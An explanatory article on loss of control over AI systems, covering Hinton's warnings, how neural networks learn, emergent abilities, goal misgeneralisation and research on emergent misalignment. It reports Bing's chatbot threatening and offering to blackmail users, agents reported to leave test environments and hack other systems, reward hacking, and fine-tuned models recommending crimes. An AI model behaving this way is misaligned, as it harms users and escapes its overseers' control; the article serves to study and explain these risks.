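# Loss of control over AI systems that learn unexpected behaviours from large datasets

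## The warning, and how a system learns from data

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and gave an interview to the New York Times. He warned that future AI systems may threaten humanity because they often learn unexpected behaviour from the data they analyse.

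Hinton, then 75, had helped to invent this technology. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) recounts that he began working on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, and joined Google when it bought his company in 2013. He had long thought that machines cleverer than people were up to 50 years away. By the time he resigned, his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He wrote in a tweet, reproduced in Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, that Google had "acted very responsibly".

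Some of the worries Hinton raised in the interview were about people misusing AI. He expected a flood of fake images, videos and text, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore", and he saw no good way to keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. He also feared that Google and Microsoft would lock themselves into a race that called for regulation. On jobs, Prakash quotes him as saying that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that". His other worries were about the systems themselves. *'Godfather of AI' quits Google and gives warning about the future* (Griffin and Massie, 2023) reports his concern that AI systems could learn unexpected, dangerous behaviour and could eventually power killer robots. Startup Daily also reports a fear that AI may acquire unexpected properties by writing programs and running them itself.

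Letting a system run the code it writes removes a check, because a person who reads a program before starting it can still refuse to run it. Hinton took the point further a few months later, telling CBS News (2023), in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, that systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that by August 2026 Hinton was commenting on AI agents (systems that take actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal) that had left their test environments and hacked into other systems.

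Hinton's practical advice in 2023 was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", but he did not ask for a halt. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and thought that China would take a big lead if the United States stopped.

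### How training changes a number

Whether the warning holds depends a good deal on how a machine learns from data. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent a piece of text, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters (also called weights or connections), which it stores and reuses for every question. Training adjusts those parameters step by step so that the outputs score better on examples or tasks. Learned behaviour is whatever the system does as a result of this training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote.

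Suppose a program predicts the price of apples by multiplying their weight by a single stored number, its only parameter. Its one training example is a receipt showing that 2 kilos cost £6. The parameter starts at 1, so the first prediction is £2, which is £4 too low. Engineers usually square the difference, so that large misses count for more and predictions that are too high or too low are treated alike. The squared error here is 16.

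The program then needs to know which way to move the number, and how far. Calculus supplies a slope, the rate at which the error changes as the parameter grows:

slope = 2 × weight × (prediction − true price) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

A negative slope means that raising the parameter lowers the error. The program moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the slope, by a fraction of the slope's size that the engineer picks in advance. Here the fraction is one tenth, so the new value is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The slope there is 2 × 2 × (5.2 − 6) = −3.2, so the second step raises the parameter by 0.32.

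| | Parameter | Predicted price | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | £2.00 | 16.00 |
| After one step | 2.60 | £5.20 | 0.64 |
| After two steps | 2.92 | £5.84 | 0.03 |

More steps would bring the number as close to 3 as anyone likes. An engineer chose the form of the sum, the measure of error and the size of the step, but nobody typed in 2.92, which the procedure worked out from the receipt. If the shop had overcharged, the same procedure would have settled on the wrong price.

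A chatbot's network differs mainly in size and in what it predicts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that publishes its models together with their training data. By Hinton's estimate, the largest chatbots of 2023 had between 500 billion and a trillion parameters, while a human brain has some 100 trillion connections (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*).

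For such a model, a training example is a stretch of text, and the task at each point is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token it knows. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "Paris" got a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; if it got 0.5, about 0.7; and if it got 1, zero. Backpropagation, which Hinton and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s, works backwards through the network to find the slope of the error for every parameter at once. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch of text.

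The apple program's one parameter has a meaning, the price per kilo, and anyone can look it up. But in a network with billions of parameters, the ability to name the capital of France depends on a great many of them together, and none of them is labelled.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers train a modern system in stages, and the source of the score changes from one stage to the next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model practises predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus for the Olmo family of models, lists web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. The developers of Olmo 3 pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens (under 2% as many) selected for code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and finally,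 for a short stage, on long documents.

The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, this took three steps. The developers first trained it on questions paired with the kind of answer they wanted, using the same next-token error as before. Next came preference tuning, where each example holds a better and a worse answer to one question and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the attempts by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running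 the code.

In reward training, people specify what counts as success but don't show the model how to solve the task. Training then strengthens whatever methods happen to score well.

Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, including about nine days of post-training, and cost $2.75 million in total. But post-training has become more important. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and Hinton is among its senior advisers.

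### What the engineers design

When the CBS interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton disagreed, saying "we designed the learning algorithm", which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. He said that when this algorithm is applied to data, it produces a complicated network that is good at doing things, though its makers do not understand exactly how. He made the same point in December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. People write a program that tells the network how to learn, he explains, but the finished system has taken its structure from the data and "it's not something that anybody programmed".

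Hinton's comparison with evolution correctly describes where the parameters come from, as the apple example shows on a small scale, but it understates how much engineers decide. They choose the texts and their proportions, write or select the model answers, and define the rewards. *Motif 3* (2026), on a language model whose data run to March 2026, describes a pretraining mixture of 19 datasets whose proportions the developers adjusted continuously during the run. Evolution has no one making such choices, so animal breeding is perhaps a closer comparison. A breeder picks which traits to favour and often gets them, but sometimes gets unwanted ones too, such as bad hips. Hinton later compared training to bringing up a child, which also leaves the adults a good deal of influence. They can reward and punish, but he thinks their main control lies in the behaviour they demonstrate.

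The contents of the data therefore matter. Two days after the New York Times article appeared, Hinton suggested at a conference that AI could learn how to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were", along with Machiavelli, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Nobody would have to teach it manipulation deliberately, because stories contain a lot of it, and predicting the next line of a story about a con man takes some grasp of how con men talk.

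### How long the reading would take

A large model's training data can be far too big for its developers to read first. The Olmo 3 corpus, which the Allen Institute published in late 2025, holds about 6 trillion tokens. Web documents in the data behind *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) average 501 words and 770 tokens, or about 0.65 words per token. At that ratio, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need about 89,000 years to read the Olmo 3 corpus.

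- 6 trillion tokens × 0.65 = 3.9 trillion words
- 3.9 trillion words ÷ 250 a minute = 15.6 billion minutes, or 260 million hours
- 260 million hours ÷ 2,920 hours a year = about 89,000 years

This estimate is rough. The corpus may repeat some texts, which would shorten the reading time, and it includes code and scientific papers, which people read more slowly than 250 words a minute. Even at twice that speed, reading it would take about 45,000 years. The corpus is not large by current standards. Motif 3's corpus has more than 15 trillion tokens by the measures other developers use, at least two and a half times as many, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Qwen 3, a comparable model from another developer, was trained on roughly six times as many tokens as their own model.

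Reading all the data would take one person 89,000 years and a thousand people 89 years, so no real project could do it. Developers instead use software to remove duplicates and favour text that scores well on some automatic measure, and they inspect samples. They can also search the data for particular things, as can outsiders in the case of Olmo 3. Many developers publish no training data, so outsiders can examine only the finished model. But searching finds only what someone thought to look for, and even a complete reading would not show which patterns in the text the network would learn.

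### Three claims in one warning

Hinton's warning, as the newspapers carried it, runs together claims that stand or fall on different evidence.

The warning's most basic claim is that systems trained on data develop unspecified behaviour, meaning learned behaviour that no designer asked for, whether welcome or not. This is to be expected, given how training works. It remains unclear how often such behaviour does harm, and whether developers can find it before they release a system.

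A stronger claim is that unexpected behaviour could threaten people as systems gain autonomy, doing more, for longer and with wider permissions, without a person approving each step. Odd behaviour in a chatbot that only produces text is mostly a nuisance. The claim that such behaviour could endanger humanity needs further premises about what the systems would do with their permissions and whether people could stop them. Hinton supports these premises with an argument about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system might set itself on the way to a given goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was still making this argument in September 2026. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accepts that the technology raises concerns but completely rejects the idea that machines will dominate people simply because they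 are smarter.

Job displacement, the loss of paid work because an AI system does the tasks instead, is a separate danger from loss of control, not an early instance of it, even though both appeared on the same list in May 2023. A firm can replace its clerks with software that does exactly what the firm asked; the clerks lose their income, but the firm still controls the software. Hinton tends to mention the two dangers together, and as late as August 2026 he paired mass unemployment with AI "going rogue" as things that companies have an interest in denying. But when the Nobel interviewer asked him to name the greatest risks, he put lost jobs, fake videos and cyber-attacks among the short-term risks, where "people are still in charge", and the possibility of AI taking over among the longer-term ones.

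## What makes a learned behaviour unexpected

Calling a behaviour unexpected can mean that nobody specified it, that nobody predicted it, that nobody wanted it, or that nobody can explain why the system does it.

A behaviour can have any of these properties without the others, and each causes a different problem. Developers can test for an unwanted behaviour before release if they foresee it, but otherwise users may find it first. If nobody can explain a behaviour, a developer who eliminates it on the test cases can't be sure that it won't return. A behaviour can also be partly specified, because engineers often specify a result but not how to achieve it.

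### A move, a translation and a threat

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone so far from the edge that commentators at first suspected a mistake. Metz (2016) reported in Wired that DeepMind's researchers later checked the part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games and found it had calculated the chance of a person playing there as about one in 10,000.

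Nobody specified the move and no expert predicted it, but it was welcome because DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and it won the game. The researchers could partly explain the move. The program had looked ahead through many possible continuations, and a network that estimated the winner had rated the resulting positions highly. But nobody could tell from the network's parameters why it rated them highly. Any system that outplays its makers will sometimes surprise them in this way, since a person who could predict every move of a stronger player would play as well as that player.

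The second case comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019), in which OpenAI researchers trained a model called GPT-2 only to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of web text. They then gave it a few English sentences paired with French ones, followed by a sentence to translate. It could translate, but badly. From French into English it scored 11.5 on a common measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Even this surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the data. When they searched the remaining text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000, including passages where an English writer quotes a French phrase and translates it. The ability was unspecified but welcome, and the French left in the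 data largely explains it.

The third case was unwelcome. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing, and within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted them. Perrigo (2023) described several in Time magazine. Marvin von Hagen, a student, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions; the chatbot called him a threat and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It told Seth Lazar, a philosopher, that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message. It had no means of carrying out these threats.

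Microsoft clearly neither specified nor wanted the threats. It is less clear whether it could have predicted them, since a user in an earlier trial had complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that the bot was rude. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which also tended to mirror the tone of the questions. This explains when the trouble occurred, but does little to explain why it took the form of threats. The company then limited each session to five questions. The limit prevented long conversations but did not change the model's parameters, so whatever had produced the threats was presumably still in the network.

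| | Specified? | Predicted? | Wanted? | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | The win, but not the move | No | Yes | In part |
| GPT-2's translations | No | As a possibility worth testing | Yes | Largely |
| Bing's threats | No | Not by Microsoft, despite an early complaint | No | Barely |

All three behaviours were unspecified, so that property alone says little about danger.

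### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

People argued about whether a machine can surprise its makers long before these systems existed. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. This kind of surprise doesn't require learning, because a programmer who writes every rule may still fail to foresee what the rules produce. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum also argued, as Grabiner (1986) recounts in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, that a programmer can get a process to work by trial and error without thoroughly understanding how it works.

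Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but thought the teacher might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Developers today are in much the same position. DeepMind could predict that AlphaGo would play strongly but could not explain why it rated a position as it did.

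Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought this ignorance was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His example was a checkers program that gave a numerical weight to each factor on a fixed list and revised the weights by checking which ones fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was markedly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

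Wiener worried mainly that people would understand their machines too late. He accepted that they might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps long after it has finished its task. A machine that works faster than its operators can follow may do harm before they know that they should stop it, and an off switch is no use until they know that. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

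A factory can do exactly what its owner specified and still produce an unwanted result. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now study two versions of this problem in trained systems. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that fits the training cases but differs from the intended aim in other cases.

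Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program of the day, replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set. The passage as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which the reprint omits.

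Samuel had a good case for his own program. In his 1959 account, he had supplied 38 features of a checkers position, of which the program used 16 at a time, and learning chose among them and set their weights. He could read any weight and say what it measured. Nobody writes a list of features for a language model. The journalist Gilbert Burck made the point in a way that suits modern systems better, writing in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it. That is still true of a trained network, since training is arithmetic performed on data. Even Bing's threats partly derive from human writing, which contains plenty of threats. But Samuel inferred what people intended from what they put into a machine, and that inference fails when they have put in trillions of tokens that nobody has read.

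Wiener was right that understanding can lag behind performance, and that this matters most when a machine acts quickly. His argument from checkers to loss of control is weaker, because Samuel could still switch off the program that could beat him at the game. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to a clever slave who comes to dominate his master, which is open to Samuel's objection that machines have no will. His bottle factory example avoids this objection because the factory could ruin its owner without having a will.

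Neither argument convinced the other side. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had thought a machine's only dangers were human stupidities in material form. Two decades of experience supported Samuel, but most of it was with programs whose rules people had written.

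### Skills that appear with scale

Turing thought a teacher could predict a learning machine's behaviour to some extent. How far this is true of language models became a subject of dispute in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their charts, scores typically stay near chance as models grow, then rise steeply. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. For four- and five-digit problems, they needed 175 billion.

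The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. They had not foreseen the ability, and they had also misjudged why GPT-3 lacked it.

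As language models are scaled up, their average error in predicting the next token falls along a regular curve, which researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. But Wei and colleagues thought nobody could predict from smaller models which skills would come with the lower error, or when.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose that a question takes ten steps, and that a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the model gets credit only when every step is right, its expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power. At 0.8 per step, the expected score is about 0.107.

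| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100% |

If each row is a larger model than the row above, the models improve steadily with size, but the last column barely changes for three rows and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.6 chance per step is more likely than not to score zero on 100 questions.

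Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other grading multiple-choice answers. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden jump in performance at larger model sizes became a gradual rise, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

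Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching can disguise gradual gains, and they found that the next-token error on six BIG-Bench tasks was already falling while the scores were still near chance. But they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because some occur in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. A model gets the mark only once the right option has the highest probability, so a gradual rise in that probability can suddenly turn a wrong answer into a right one.

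The metric argument makes sudden jumps in ability much less mysterious, but they can still surprise people in practice. A payment with nine of ten account digits right still goes to the wrong place, and a break-in that fails at its ninth step may do little damage. The all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for tasks like these, so a system can become useful or dangerous quite suddenly while its underlying skill improves steadily. Measuring the separate steps gives more warning than counting only complete successes.

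### Forecasting abilities

Later work suggests that researchers can forecast some abilities in models somewhat more capable than those they have tested. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared the scores of about 100 existing models. They found that several abilities that had looked emergent follow smooth S-shaped curves, which can be estimated from weaker models alone. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. This worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power, which is less than the gap between some successive generations.

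Other evidence points to real thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their average next-token error drops below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, still treats such abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

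Progress also remains uneven across tasks, which a single trend line would not show. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because leading ones reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Model size is also a less useful basis for forecasts now that more of the improvement comes from post-training.

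Even a good forecast of this kind requires an existing test. It can estimate how well a larger model will add or translate, but to predict whether a chatbot will threaten a student who has published its instructions, a developer would first have to think of measuring that tendency.

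## How training data lead to behaviour nobody asked for

Many different rules can fit the same training examples but give different results in new cases, so the examples alone cannot determine how a system will behave outside them. Training produces one of these rules, depending partly on the data and partly on which rules are easiest for the learning procedure to learn. Because all of these rules score well on the examples, a good score does not show developers which one the network has learned.

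### Four rules for telling wolves from dogs

Suppose a developer trains software to tell wolves from dogs, using photos in which every wolf has a long muzzle and stands in snow, while every dog has a short muzzle and stands on grass. Suppose also that the software registers only whether the muzzle is long and whether there is snow. That allows four kinds of photo, and a rule must label each kind wolf or dog. The training photos settle two of the labels and leave the other two open, so four rules fit every training photo.

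| Rule: answer "wolf" if there is | Wolf in snow (in training) | Dog on grass (in training) | Wolf on grass (new) | Dog in snow (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a long muzzle | wolf | dog | wolf | dog |
| snow | wolf | dog | dog | wolf |
| a long muzzle or snow | wolf | dog | wolf | wolf |
| a long muzzle and snow | wolf | dog | dog | dog |

The developer wanted only the top rule. A thousand more photos of wolves in snow would not rule out any of the others. But one photo of a wolf on grass would rule out two of them, and adding a photo of a dog in snow would leave only the muzzle rule.

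The same point holds for any learning system. Write the training data as n pairs, each an input x with its correct answer y, and let f be any function that the network could compute with some setting of its parameters. The functions that fit the data well enough form a set:

S(ε) = { f : average error of f on the n training pairs ≤ ε }

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest average error that counts as a good fit. In the apple example, one receipt left only one function with zero error, the one that multiplies by 3. A network with billions of parameters can compute so many functions that S(ε) is usually enormous, and the functions in it can give different outputs for an input that is not among the n pairs. Philosophers call this underdetermination by data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a similar problem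 in machine learning underspecification.

Where training ends in this set depends partly on the learning procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. This bias comes from the design of the network, its starting parameters and the way training adjusts them. Snow covers much of a picture and is easy to detect, so a procedure that follows the steepest fall in error is likely to learn to detect snow before muzzles.

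In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 hand-picked images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed people ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but it had labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as a possible basis for its answers. Trust fell sharply once the researchers showed which parts of each picture had determined the answer.

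### The agent that ran past the coin

An AI system that acts, rather than only classifying things, can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, using simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

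The trained agent played well. When the researchers put the coin at random places in new levels, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right. The researchers also tested whether it had learned to head for the wall instead, but further experiments supported "go right".

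Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary failure of skill, in which an agent does nothing sensible when faced with something new. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays capable but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one. Their formal definition requires that the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting, and that its path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is a mechanism with no goal. The definition does not require the agent to have wishes. The researchers consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do far more harm than one that blunders.

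Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the training procedure's biases. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the data favoured neither. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time.

Later researchers reproduced the CoinRun result and measured how little the coin influenced the agent. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, because a character running right often hits a coin by accident. The baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can therefore get the coin almost 60% of the time while hardly pursuing it, so test scores can be misleading about what an agent has learned to do.

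A small change to the training data can correct this kind of behaviour if someone knows what to vary. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. An agent that only ran right would have lost at most 2% of its reward during training, but even that small loss was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. The researchers knew which rule they wanted to exclude, but the developers of a general-purpose model cannot list every rule that happens to fit their data.

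Evidence of the same failure in such models is weaker. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems from before mid-2025 and rated goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it, but from few studies or narrow experimental settings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate how likely the failure is.

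### Insecure code and bad advice

Training a language model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. Researchers study this effect through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to a particular job. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. Betley's team named this emergent misalignment. A misaligned system is one disposed to act against the intentions of developers, users or society.

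The experiment had two controls. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code instead, it did not become misaligned, so training on code was not in itself the cause. They also kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. Almost the same code therefore had different effects depending on the apparent reason for writing it.

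The wolf example helps explain how this is possible. The rules "put security holes in code" and "harm the person who is asking" both fit all 6,000 examples, but only the second, broader rule affects answers to questions about history or money. The harm rule doesn't fit the educational version very well, because there the user asked for the flaw.

How often the model misbehaves depends on the questions. The widely repeated rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. That would still be alarming in a product with millions of users, though the model mostly answered normally.

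Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and prepared a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer but not on the correct ones. When a version fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch bad data by reading them. Other teams have produced the effect in other ways, including through reward hacking.

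In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that the insecure-code result held for GPT-4o but appeared in both of two training runs for only two of 12 openly available models. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), were among the largest. They also measured the gap between each model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code, to exclude damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Across 13 models, this gap tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and they suggest that the effect only occurs in models above some threshold of size.

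The kind of data matters at least as much. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the same study showed the insecure-code effect in only one of its two runs. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a later Llama model of the same size went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in all 12 open models after training on reckless medical advice. This result partly reflects the training itself, since their test covers safety and harm, and a model taught to be careless with patients will do badly on it without generalising very far.

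### A change in the supposed author

Training a model on bad code can lead to criminal behaviour, and one explanation starts with pretraining, where a model predicts the next token more easily if it can tell a doctor's writing from a troll's. On this account, the model learns to represent many kinds of author, which researchers often call personas, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, its usual voice. Fine-tuning on answers that a helpful assistant would be unlikely to write then shifts the model towards the kind of author who would write them, and the model also picks up that author's other habits.

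Betley and colleagues' later work on "weird generalization" fits this explanation well. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it then answered as if it were living in the 19th century. The data contained nothing harmful, but anyone who regularly used those names probably lived then.

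Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, illustrates how weak clues can add up. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% probability that the author it should imitate is hostile and a 99.9% probability that the author is helpful. Suppose also that each training example is 1.1 times as probable if the author is hostile, and that the examples are independent. The odds after n examples are:

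odds = (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × 1.1ⁿ

For 100 examples, 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,781, so the odds are about 13.8 to 1, or a probability of about 93%.

| Examples | Probability of a hostile author |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 10.5% |
| 75 | 56% |
| 100 | 93% |

Each example is weak evidence, but together the examples reverse the conclusion. The educational control also fits this account. If the user has asked for vulnerable code to teach a class, a helpful author is as likely as a hostile one to supply it, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

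These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured a prior of 0.1% or a ratio of 1.1 in a real model, and the answer is very sensitive to them. With a ratio of 1.01, 100 examples would raise the probability only to about 0.3%, and it would take almost 700 to reach even odds. Training examples from the same source are also not independent, so 100 of them may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. Finally, training follows slopes, as in the apple example, rather than applying Bayes' rule, so it may not end up where the rule would.

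The Bayesian picture has some indirect support. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares how well a model predicts text in a character's voice when its instructions mention that character and when they don't. Without that mention, the model assigns much lower probabilities to the opening tokens, but it catches up over the next several dozen. This is consistent with the model initially expecting the assistant's voice and revising that expectation as it reads, though the paper calls this interpretation speculative. The experiment did not change the model's parameters, so it cannot show that fine-tuning works the same way.

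### Looking for the author inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the supposed author in GPT-4o's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists down into about 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can often guess its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most.

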